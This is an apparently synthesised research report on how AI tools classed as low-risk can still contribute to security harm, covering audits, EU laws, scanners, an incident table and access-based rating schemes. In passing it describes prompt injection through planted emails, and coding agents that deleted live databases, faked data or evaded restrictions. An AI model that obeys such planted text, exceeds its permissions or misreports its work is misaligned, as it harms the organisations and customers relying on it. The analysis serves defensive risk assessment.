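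An audit by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), covers the 82 AI uses in operation in the department's 2024 inventory. Of these, 73 (89%) went into operation without authorisation, and two of the other nine lacked required documents. The inspectors also selected eight uses that looked potentially high-impact and found that the department had not performed or documented the required reviews. Officials said they had not updated or written any policies for AI.

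The inspectors blame a decision to put the introduction of AI ahead of security controls. They also couldn't confirm that the inventory was complete, because it relied on staff reporting their own tools once a year.

The audit is limited evidence about low-risk tools because it covers one department and doesn't specify how many of the 73 were code assistants or summarisers. A missing authorisation also doesn't mean a breach occurred. But the audit undermines the assumption that tools classified as low-risk still get a security review, since the AI review and the security review were missing together at USDA.

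A second safeguard has become more flexible. In January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* ended a government-wide policy under which software producers attested that they had followed secure development practices. The office called that process burdensome and unproven. Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software, but each now designs checks to match its own view of the risk and may keep using the old attestation form. This could produce better checks, since a signed form proves little, but it also lets an agency that considers code assistants harmless ask less of their suppliers.

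M-25-21 requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a significant modification, but only for high-impact AI. If a low-risk assistant gains access to a new database, any reassessment has to come from the authorisation process.

### Four European laws

The EU has no single equivalent of the authorisation to operate, but four laws partly overlap with it: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance, and the Cyber Resilience Act for software and devices.

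| Law | Whom it binds | Does it reach an internal code assistant or summariser? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data, and suppliers that do so for them | Yes, if the tool processes personal data, as most summarisers do | Trade secrets, source code and other information that isn't about identifiable people |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, transport and health | Yes, as part of the organisation's own systems | Most small firms and many sectors |
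| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, and some of their technology suppliers | Yes, as technology the firm uses | Almost everyone outside finance |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of software and devices sold in the EU | Only as the provider's product, and usually only if customers install it | Software built for a firm's own use, and most services that run remotely |

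DORA is the best example of ordinary security rules that could catch what the AI classification misses. It requires the Vienna bank to document its technology and how the parts depend on each other, limit access to what people and programs need, and keep a register of its technology suppliers. A bank that did all this thoroughly would probably have found the three-year-old payments password in the settings file, whatever class its AI committee gave the assistant. NIS2 also covers access control and supplier security but leaves organisations a lot of freedom in how they manage them.

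The GDPR requires security that suits the risk, and an assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. This second review adds much less protection than it appears to if it and the AI review both rely on one employee's description of the tool. At the bank, the team that told the AI committee that the code assistant handled no customer data would presumably tell the data-protection officer the same thing. The officer would then see no reason for an assessment, and both reviews would miss the real customer records in the test data.

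The Cyber Resilience Act approaches risk quite differently from Annex III. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) quotes a recital on how even less critical software can help an attacker make a first break-in and then move to other systems. Every product the law covers must therefore meet its basic security requirements. A product's purpose still affects how strictly it is assessed. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the Commission adopted in July, explains that only a product's core functionality determines whether it belongs to the classes that face tougher assessment.

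The law also covers tools that change after approval better than the AI Act does. According to Orrick, an update can count as a "substantial modification" if it significantly alters the product's security risk, even if its intended purpose stays the same. The manufacturer must then reassess the affected parts. An update that turned an installed code assistant into an agent could plausibly qualify.

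However, most of these duties start only on 11 December 2027. They also fall on the manufacturer, so the bank could still give a secure agent a password that allows dangerous access. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* adds that software a company's own IT team builds purely for internal use is out of scope, so the Act would not cover an agent that the bank built for itself.

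According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or of a severe incident affecting its security. A full notification is due within 72 hours and a final report later. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) confirms that the reporting platform opened on time. These duties should produce better records of real attacks, but on the known facts they would not have covered EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's summariser, because nobody has found evidence of an attack that used it.

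Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers the flaw behind the dental firm's breach depends largely on how the firm delivers its software. If the 300 clinics install the program, the Act will cover it and probably the firm's servers that it relies on. If the clinics log in through a browser, the same missing check will usually fall outside the Act, because Orrick reports that software which runs remotely is regularly out of scope. The GDPR applies in both cases because the firm holds patient records. It gives the firm a strong reason to prevent the breach, but no way to find the faulty line of code.

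### What scanners and reviewers catch

Technical checks are meant to find the faulty line of code. In August 2026, Surikov tested an automatic check on 26 programming tasks with four Claude models. After a model wrote a program, a second instance of the same model reviewed it, and the first then repaired the code using the review and some background on similar flaws. Two scanners counted suspicious patterns before and after the repair.

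The average number of scanner findings per program fell by 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78, and by 57% when the model also received the scanners' own warnings. The share of programs with no findings rose from 31–54%, depending on the model, to 65–75%. This is a substantial improvement for a check that runs in the background.

The 57% doesn't show what share of the real vulnerabilities the scanners found, though, because nobody knew how many the programs contained. In the more successful version, the model also repaired its code to satisfy the same two scanners used to grade it. Surikov didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked, and a model can remove a warning by removing the feature that triggered it.

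Repairs also introduced at least one new type of finding in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the check. A company that lets AI repair its code therefore needs to scan that code again.

Surikov lists what scanners tend to miss: errors of logic, flaws in how a program verifies its users, and problems that depend on context or appear only when the program runs. The dental firm's missing check is one such error. AI models were also weak on access control in laboratory tests, so a scanner may be least useful for catching the mistakes an assistant is most likely to make.

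Dependency checks compare the outside packages in a project with lists of known vulnerabilities, so they can't find a flaw in the company's own code. They also depend on how quickly new vulnerabilities are added to the lists. GitHub's Dependabot, for example, sends alerts based on advisories that GitHub's staff have reviewed. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that the median wait between a project's own public warning and GitHub's review rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 41.4 days in September.

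During those six weeks, a company that relies on such alerts may not hear about a flaw that any attacker can read about. GitHub blames the delay on a surge in volume. It reviewed 1,560 advisories in May, more than five times its usual monthly number. Segal and colleagues suggest that coding agents may add to such queues by making changes easier to prepare, but they didn't measure this.

That is the best available figure on whether reviewers are keeping up, but it concerns GitHub's handling of security warnings, not how carefully programmers check each other's work. None of these studies measured what share of flaws human reviewers catch. Even so, a rise in the number of changes could leave reviewers much less time for each one. If ten reviewers each have 20 hours a week to review 1,000 changes, they can spend 12 minutes on each. If AI triples the number of changes, the same hours allow only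 four minutes each.

Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at USDA, told a conference in October that government no longer had the staff for a person to check everything. An official at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping people involved, so this view isn't shared across government.

Rojas wants agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run alone only where an agency monitors its networks and has a very good system for managing risk. That design is sensible, but five months earlier his department's inspectors had found that the department hadn't adequately assessed the risks of its AI uses. The change also matters for company tiers, because a template that puts a tool in the lowest tier because a human decides depends on that human having time to review the tool's output.

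### When AI repairs the flaws

AI models can also find and fix vulnerabilities, and a fair comparison has to count those fixes. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a test on code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers scanned 2,315 pieces of code and checked the warnings by hand, confirming 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. They then gave those files to three AI models from 2025.

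| Model | Vulnerabilities found, of 56 | Vulnerabilities repaired, of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 (82%) | 42 (75%) |
| GPT-5 | 44 (79%) | 44 (79%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 (80%) | 43 (77%) |

A year earlier, the rates had been about 50%, and today's models are considerably stronger than any of these three. Unlike Surikov's percentages, these are detection rates against a known list of flaws, but the list came from scanners, so it excludes flaws scanners can't detect.

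The models also raised false alarms. They flagged several possible vulnerabilities in a file containing a single harmless line that wrote a message to an error log. False alarms matter a great deal when real flaws are rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 files are vulnerable, and that a model flags 80% of those and 5% of the sound ones. It would produce 65 warnings, 16 of them correct, and miss four vulnerable files. Sorting 65 warnings is much less work than reading 1,000 files, but somebody still has to do it. Checking scanner warnings by hand was the researchers' main bottleneck.

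AI is also being used in real repairs. Segal and colleagues collected all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026, followed their links to the code changes they cite, and looked for signs of a coding agent. They found them in 469 advisories. In 448 of these, the record of a cited change explicitly credited an AI tool. In the other 21, the change had only added instructions or settings for an agent, which doesn't show that an agent wrote anything.

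The share of advisories involving AI-associated changes rose from 1.0% of those published in 2025 to 4.1% of those published in 2026, with monthly shares of 6.4% to 9.9% between July and September. Of the 469 flaws, 49 were critical and 200 were high-severity, roughly the same mix as in other advisories. Missing authorisation, the type of flaw in the dental firm's download button, accounted for 29.

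These figures show that developers use AI when they fix serious vulnerabilities in public software, but not how much of each fix the AI wrote, whether a person rewrote it, or whether it worked. Some of the cited changes may be tests or release notes rather than the repair. Segal and colleagues also had to discard 29 advisories that appeared to credit an AI agent but in fact credited a human contributor named Devin. The true number of AI-assisted fixes could still be higher, since projects often lose these credits when they combine several changes into one.

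The study also can't show whether AI removes more vulnerabilities than it adds, because it doesn't count the flaws that AI introduced. An advisory describes a flaw that has already become public, so a repair at that stage protects the users who install it but comes too late for anyone who has lost data.

### Access that nobody adds up

The hardest case for the defence is one in which every rule applies and every reviewer does the job properly. Suppose the Vienna bank finds the old payments password, removes it, and then gives its coding agent four connections over the following year:

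- The agent can read the support team's inbox, so that it can look up bug reports. The data-protection officer approves this because the agent may only read.
- It can query a copy of the payments database. The database team approves this because the copy is read-only and the bank's staff are the only users.
- It can install packages from outside the bank. The security team approves this because a dependency check runs on each one.
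- It can post progress notes to a website that it shares with a contractor. The project manager approves this because the notes contain no customer data.

Each decision is reasonable, but together they let the agent read emails from strangers, see payment records and write outside the bank. An instruction planted in one email could be enough to make the agent send the records out, and no scanner would detect this because none of the code is faulty. After the leak, the bank would probably be in breach of its duties under the GDPR, which covers the records, and DORA, which covers the systems. DORA also requires the bank to document how its systems depend on each other, which gives it a reason to review the whole arrangement before a leak. But the bank can keep that record system by system and never list what one agent can reach.

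The way organisations divide up their reviews suggests that a tool can pass every review without anyone examining the combination. No public investigation has documented this at a company, and how often it happens is unknown. The closest case is Cline's bug-sorting agent, which had publishing credentials within its reach, but Cline hasn't described what reviews it carried out beforehand.

USDA has promised its inspectors that by 31 December 2026 it will have a process for reviewing a system's authorisation whenever someone introduces AI into it. This would close part of the gap. Such a process would catch the bank's agent when it was first introduced, but it would catch the fourth connection only if the department treats new access for an existing agent as a new introduction of AI.

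## How much serious harm has come from tools of this kind?

Six of the 16 incidents in the table below caused confirmed harm at the organisation level or beyond, and the AI's own action caused the harm in only one of those six. Neither the public accounts nor three large incident collections include the tools' risk classifications, so nobody can yet calculate how often tools classified as low-risk contribute to serious harm.

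### What would prove the claim

To prove that a correctly classified low-risk tool can contribute to serious harm, a single case would need to establish that:

- the tool was in a low class and belonged there, ideally from a form dated before the incident
- the tool made the harm more likely or larger than it would have been if people had done the same work by hand
- the harm reached the organisation level or spread further, and a victim or investigator has confirmed it

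A high severity score like EchoLeak's doesn't meet the last condition.

The one new case in the table is from April 2026, when a coding agent in Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software that car-rental businesses depend on. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent was working on a test version of the system but used a token with broad permissions. The hosting company later helped recover data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers.

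In the table, AI is the cause if the tool's own output or action did the damage, a carrier if data, credentials or malicious code passed through the tool or its connections, and a bystander if the harm didn't depend on it. If no harm occurred, the last column gives the part AI would have played.

| Incident | Route | Harm confirmed | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | Disclosure | Unclear, organisation-level at most | Carrier |
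| EchoLeak, 2025 | Disclosure | None | Carrier |
| Copilot label fault, 2026 | Disclosure | None | Cause |
| Johns Hopkins, 2026 | Disclosure | At least organisation-level | Carrier |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Supply chain | None | Carrier |
| Nx, 2025 | Supply chain | Spreading | Bystander |
| Cline, 2026 | Supply chain | Contained | Carrier |
| Cursor, 2026 | Supply chain | Organisation-level, partly spreading | Carrier |
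| North Korean package added by an agent | Supply chain | None | Carrier |
| Replit, 2025 | Access | Contained | Cause |
| Drift, 2025 | Access | Spreading | Carrier |
| Kiro, 2025 | Access | Contained | Cause, though Amazon blames permissions |
| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Access | Organisation-level, partly spreading | Carrier |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Access | Spreading | Cause |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Access | Contained | Cause |
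| False police tip, 2026 | Access | None | Cause |

AI caused six of the incidents, and only one of these, PocketOS, involved serious harm. It was a carrier in nine, four of them serious. So far, more of the serious cases have come from what passes through these tools than from what the models do by themselves. Six serious cases out of 16 is not a rate of serious harm, since these incidents became known because something had gone wrong.

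The Vercel incident comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The attacker got in through Context.ai, a route that wouldn't have existed if the employee had worked without the tool, and the harm reached Vercel's customers. A committee would presumably have put the tool in a low tier, but no form is public to confirm this. At PocketOS, an AI more clearly did the damage, but the incident is weaker evidence against low-risk classes. Like Replit's agent, the PocketOS agent would presumably fall outside Annex III but not fit the lowest company tier.

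None of the 16 incidents started with a vulnerability in AI-written code, although that is the route in the dental firm's example and the one researchers have tested most. This route may be rare, but it would also be very hard to see in the breach data.

### What the records count

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 31,000 security incidents. Over 22,000 of these were breaches, meaning an unauthorised person definitely obtained data. The cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Verizon records who was behind each case and what they did, but the categories it describes don't include an AI risk class.

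Verizon's breach figures don't record who or what wrote the faulty code. Attackers exploited a vulnerability to get in in about 6,200 (31%) of the 19,905 breaches for which Verizon analysed the means of entry. If AI had written the faulty code in 1% of those 6,200 breaches, it would have contributed to about 60 of them, and Verizon's figures would be the same.

Verizon's data on how staff use AI are more directly relevant. The share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. Verizon also analysed 858,440 alerts from software that monitors for sensitive data sent to AI tools. Staff most often sent source code, and 3.2% of policy violations involved research or technical documents. If that share applies to all the alerts, about 27,000 involved such documents. These are violations of company rules rather than confirmed breaches, so they show that staff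 often risk exposing sensitive data but don't measure how often harm results.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards based on news reports. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort the news into incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. In September 2026, the monitor's public list, *AIM*, held about 17,629 incidents and hazards combined. That total is not a count of harmful events, because the hazards include speeches and announcements, such as recent entries for a warning from China's minister of state security about espionage and a statement by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that they would slow down AI development.

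Language models also write the monitor's summaries, which can be wrong. For example, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin got his data back. Entries can include the type of harm, the industry and how independently the AI acted, but they don't include a risk class.

The AI Incident Database also relies mainly on news, but people review each case before adding it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries between May and July 2026. Only 11 are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and at least five of those involve bots that serve the public or criminals using AI. The clearest example involving an internal AI tool is an agent at Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees. Atherton, who edits the database, warns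 against treating such groups as measures of how often incidents happen, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, entries can record the sector, the technology, the kind of failure and the harm, but again not the risk class. Even counting the incidents that involve code assistants is difficult. The database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* page lists four incidents but omits PocketOS, the most serious case of this kind.

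One project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, assigns classes after the fact, using a language model to estimate from the database's reports where each system would fall under the EU AI Act. It puts 5% of incidents in the prohibited class and 26% in the high-risk class, which leaves about 69% in lower classes. That share is weak evidence that low classifications of internal tools hide a great deal of harm, because the most common purpose of the systems in the data is making deepfake videos, which has little to do with a bank's code assistant.

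The 69% should also be compared with the share of all AI systems that fall below the high-risk class. If that share were 90%, those systems would account for 69% of the incidents, and the other 10% of systems would account for 31%. An average system below the high-risk class would then be about a quarter as likely to appear in the database as one in the higher classes, which is roughly what a good classification should achieve.

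The classes are also unreliable. In MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately classified ten incidents and agreed only moderately on the EU class, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With the original instructions, four of the eight language models tested agreed with the experts' joint answer less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the joint answer at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but this test used the same ten incidents. Even a perfect classification would show only how an outsider would class the system after reading the news, not what the organisation decided before the incident.

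These records therefore can't provide a rate, but they show how uncertain any estimate must be. The table has five serious cases between August 2025 and October 2026 in which AI was the cause or a carrier: Drift, PocketOS, Vercel, Cursor and Johns Hopkins. If 100,000 organisations used such tools in that period, five cases would be a rate of 0.005%, or 0.5% if only one case in 100 becomes public. Counting victims instead of incidents makes just as much difference, because the 700 organisations that the Drift theft potentially affected would alone be 0.7% of the 100,000.

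### Two readings of the same record

Sceptics can point out that most of the incidents did little damage and that the serious ones involved stolen tokens, keys leaked by suppliers and programs with too many permissions, all of which were problems long before language models. Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, urges companies to stop treating AI as a separate category of threat. His evidence is mainly about attackers' use of AI. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 malicious users of Claude and found that they mostly sought help with well-known techniques. The study didn't cover companies' own tools, but the incidents in the table fit the same pattern.

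The growth in use also supports the sceptics. If ordinary office AI were very dangerous, a threefold rise in regular users should have produced more than a handful of confirmed serious cases. This argument is reasonable, but the limits of Verizon's data weaken it. The data ends on 31 October 2025, before coding agents reached their present abilities, and it could include breaches that began with an AI tool without anyone being able to identify them.

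The age of these failures matters less for classification than the sceptics suggest. If a committee approves a connection because the tool has a harmless purpose, and a thief then uses that connection to steal customers' data, the customers are harmed even if the method is 20 years old. But the similarity to older failures suggests that companies may already have the right defences and be failing to apply them to AI tools.

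Some near misses support the opposite reading. The mild outcomes at Amazon Q and Cline depended on an attacker's mistake and an attacker's choice, respectively, so they are no reason to expect the next one to be mild. Other near misses are reassuring, such as Okta's, where a restriction on the stolen Drift token kept the thieves out. A simple count of near misses would therefore mix cases where luck prevented the harm, which are evidence of danger, with cases where a safeguard did, which are evidence of safety.

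Normal accident theory offers a more general reason for concern. It holds that complex systems will eventually have severe accidents because their parts interact in ways nobody fully foresees. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) applies this theory to AI models that people use for many different tasks. The theory makes a serious accident more plausible, but it doesn't predict when one will happen.

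Some cases almost certainly go unreported. Atherton told Booth (*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026) that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Booth adds that the EU and Californian laws on reporting AI incidents cover only the most serious ones. Verizon describes a "culture of secrecy" around breaches in general.

The known deletions by coding agents also come from an unusual group of people, those who were free to talk about them. Lemkin posted about his on X. The AI Incident Database's other cases include an investor whose agent deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder, and a software engineer, Bruno Lemos, whose agent wiped a live database because the project's test settings pointed to it. If an agent did the same thing at the Vienna bank, the programmer using it would tell a manager, and the public would probably never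 hear of it.

Under-reporting probably hides some kinds of harm more than others. Data-protection laws often require organisations to tell people when their records have leaked, so the loss of a million patients' files is hard to hide. The missing cases are more likely to be short outages, lost trade secrets and thefts that nobody noticed. If so, the true number of contained incidents could be many times the public number, while the number of very large ones might be only slightly higher.

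### What evidence would settle it

A regulator could provide better evidence by requiring every firm in one industry to report its incidents, or to report that it had none. Each incident report would need to state the tool's risk class before the incident, what the tool could access, and whether luck or a safeguard had limited the harm. If the sceptics are right, serious incidents would be no more common at firms that use these tools than at similar firms that don't, and safeguards would have stopped most of the near misses. If the other side is right, the reports would reveal many previously unknown cases, especially where a tool classed as low-risk had wide access.

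Counting serious incidents alone might not quickly show whether the tools increase risk. Suppose that 0.1% of firms without the tools have a serious incident each year and that the tools double the risk. Among 10,000 firms of each kind, there would be about 10 incidents a year without the tools and 20 with them, a gap that could occasionally arise by chance. Near misses are more common, so counting them would give an answer sooner.

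*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out an OECD reporting form with 29 questions, narrowed from a possible 88. The seven mandatory questions cover the type and severity of harm and, according to the OECD, the connection between the AI system and the incident. Burges Salmon, a law firm, notes that the form also covers how independently the system acted. The answers would help distinguish tools that caused harm from those that were merely present, but a regulator would still need to know how many firms use the tools without incident.

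### When many firms depend on one tool

Average rates leave out the danger of many firms failing at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure every year. If their risks are independent, about one firm fails each year. If all 1,000 depend on a single tool with the same 0.1% chance of failing, nothing happens in most years, but about once in 1,000 years they all fail together.

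| | Independent risks | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that five or more firms fail in a year | About 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a year | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The law firm Baker Donelson reports that the average data breach in IBM's 2026 study cost $4.99 million. At about $5 million per failure, both columns average $5 million a year. With independent risks, losses would reach $25 million or more in about one year in 270, but a single failure of the shared tool would cost the 1,000 firms a total of $5 billion. Insurers and security specialists who can easily help one firm a year couldn't help 1,000 in the same week.

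A firm that classifies the tool for itself has no reason to notice this. It sees a 0.1% risk in both cases, and its template has no question about how many other firms use the same tool.

Shared risks also make a record without failures much less reassuring. If the 1,000 firms had independent annual risks of 0.1%, the chance of five years without any failure would be under 1%, so five such years would be good evidence that the true risk was lower. If the firms all relied on one tool with that same risk, the chance would be 99.5%, and it would still be 95% if the tool were ten times as dangerous. The small number of serious cases so far is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent separate failures, but very weak evidence against a rare shared one.

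Real firms are somewhere between the two columns. The Drift theft potentially affected more than 700 organisations through one supplier, but Okta was protected by its restriction. Similarly, firms that stayed on an older version of Nx avoided the malicious release. But dependence on suppliers seems to be growing. Munera notes that the share of breaches involving a third party rose from 30% to 48% in a year, though most of these breaches presumably had nothing to do with AI.

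AI may add a less visible kind of shared failure. Code assistants built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so thousands of companies could end up with similar vulnerabilities in programs they wrote separately. An attacker who learned to exploit one program could then try the others. In Veracode's tests, models often failed to avoid particular types of flaw, which makes this plausible, but no known attack has worked this way.

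Sharing a tool has advantages too. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, which protected every customer at once. If 1,000 firms had run their own summarisers, each would have had to make its own fix. A large provider may also be better at security than most of its customers. If moving to a shared tool cut the yearly chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.01%, the average harm would fall by 90%. The worst year would be ten times rarer, but it would still affect all 1,000 firms.

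## Should tools be classified by what they can access instead of what they are for?

An organisation needs to consider both what an internal AI tool can access and what it is for. Access is the better guide to the harm the tool could do through a leak, a theft or a mistaken action, while purpose is the better guide to unfair decisions. Several published rules for AI agents start from what the agent can access, but all are voluntary, and none comes with data on whether the organisations that follow it have fewer incidents.

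A committee that classified tools by access would ask four questions about each one:

- What data can it read, including data that its normal work doesn't need?
- What can it change, delete or send without a person's approval?
- How easily can outsiders put text in front of it?
- How far does its output spread?

The first three questions cover disclosure and misuse of access, whether by accident or through prompt injection. The question about output isn't strictly about access, but the scheme needs it to cover flawed code, because an assistant that can read almost nothing can still write twenty lines that run at 300 clinics.

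### Rules that already start from access

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison warned about combining private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, the combination behind flaws such as EchoLeak. Suppliers had promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that he had seen, usually by closing the way out. But a user who connects tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination, and no single supplier can then fix it. Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely.

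He distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. His warning has no official status, and it describes one dangerous combination rather than a system for classifying tools.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably stop prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session:

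- It processes text that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's, because an agent that can alter records counts even if it can't send anything out. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent can access and change a company's live systems, so the company filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it.

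Cline's bug-sorting agent would have failed this test because it read strangers' bug reports, could run commands and could reach publishing credentials. But an agent that reads only trusted text could pass and still delete a live database by mistake, as the agent at PocketOS did. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own errors or excessive permissions. The rule is Meta's voluntary guidance for developers.

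The strongest official support for considering what a tool can access is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies state that an agent's permissions "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. They advise organisations to grant only the permissions a task needs, and never to give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

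They also recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is more precise than classifying the whole tool. For example, the dental firm's support assistant could be free to look up a clinic's opening hours but need approval to delete the clinic's account. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that carried out a user's request partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The agent couldn't undo the removal, so a check on reversibility might have prevented it.

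The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks has a weakness, because an organisation that judges tasks by purpose could decide that fixing a bug is low-risk whatever credentials the agent holds. In one of the agencies' own hypothetical scenarios, an organisation checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent and can then approve payments.

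All of this guidance is advisory, as is a later list of ten practices from NIST and two American cyber agencies, reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). The list covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with agents, so it is mostly about what to do when limits on access have failed.

NIST is also developing security control overlays for AI. A control is a single safeguard, such as a limit on who can log in, and NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with guidance. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, there will be separate overlays for AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents. That would distinguish a coding agent from a code assistant even though both write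 code. (The project had "Securing AI Systems" in its title until October 2026, when NIST renamed it because an executive order told departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

NIST has not yet published the overlays that matter most for internal tools, those for assistants and agents. It had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. A year later, its project page listed only a concept paper and an outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covers predictive AI, not assistants or agents. Organisations will be free to adopt as many or as few of the finished overlays' suggestions as they like.

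### Three tools, rated twice

The following scale is an illustration. No regulator or company uses it, and the cut-offs are arbitrary.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Nothing confidential | One team's confidential material | Data on many people, or powerful credentials |
| What can it do? | Only suggest text | Make changes that are easy to undo | Change live systems or contact outsiders |
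| Does it read outsiders' text? | No | Sometimes | Routinely |
| How far does its output spread? | To one user | Across the organisation | To customers or the public |

A total of 0 to 4 puts a tool in the low class, 5 or 6 in the medium class, and 7 or 8 in the high class.

Suppose the dental firm applies the scale to three tools. Its meeting summariser can search every recording and chat that its user can open, including many calls in which clinics discuss patients. Its code assistant runs on the developer's computer without network access and can read one product's code, from which the firm has removed all passwords. Its coding agent has a credential for the live patient database and reads bug reports from clinics.

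| | Meeting summariser | Code assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class by purpose alone | Low | Low | Low |
| What it can read | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| What it can do | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Outsiders' text | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spread of output | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Class by access | Medium | Low | High |

The summariser moves up one class and the coding agent moves up two. The code assistant stays in the low class, which is reasonable if we consider only leaks and deletions. But a tool of this kind wrote the faulty download button, and the code assistant's modest total obscures its score of 2 for spread.

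The firm could use the highest answer instead of the total, as FIPS 199 does for information systems. All three tools would then be in the high class, so the label would no longer help the firm decide which to examine first. Meta's rule, by contrast, flags only the coding agent, because the other two can't act.

It may be better to keep the answers separate and attach a check to each. A 2 for reading would lead to a review of file permissions, and a 2 for spread would lead to security tests on the code. The code assistant would then skip the permissions review and get the security tests it needs.

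An access rating also gives people a reason to reduce access, because doing so lowers the rating, whereas it would not change a class based on purpose. If the firm removed the coding agent's live credential and let it change only a side branch of the project, the agent would score 1 for reading and 1 for actions, lowering its total from 8 to 6.

However, the scale badly underrates the tools that purpose-based classes were designed for. Suppose the firm buys an AI system that ranks job applicants. It reads 30 CVs (1 point), all written by outsiders (2 points). It only suggests a ranking and shows it to one recruiter, which adds no points. Its score of 3 puts it in the low class, although it could unfairly deny people jobs. The EU AI Act would rightly class it as high-risk. A firm that adopted access ratings would therefore have to keep its questions about purpose and use whichever class was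 stricter.

### When to classify a tool again

A rating based on a tool's access goes out of date faster than one based on its purpose, because access changes more often. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends classifying advanced AI systems repeatedly, at points set in advance, and considering both their abilities and the setting in which people use them. The paper is about the most capable models, but its reasoning also applies to office tools.

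OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security chiefs, recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or starts running somewhere new, if the change could alter its impact. The table applies the same idea to internal tools in general.

| Change | What may be out of date | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| A new connection | What the tool reads, and whose text it sees | Answer all four questions again, counting the old connections too |
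| A new permission | What it can do | Check whether a person can undo the new action |
| A new model | Earlier tests of how it behaves | Repeat the tests, even if its access is the same |
| A new default setting | Whether a person approves each step | Compare the settings with the original form |
| A new use for its output | How far a mistake can spread | Decide who checks the output first |

A new model is the least obvious of these, since it may have the same permissions as the old one. But it may introduce different flaws into code, or be better at getting around restrictions, which some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have done on government websites.

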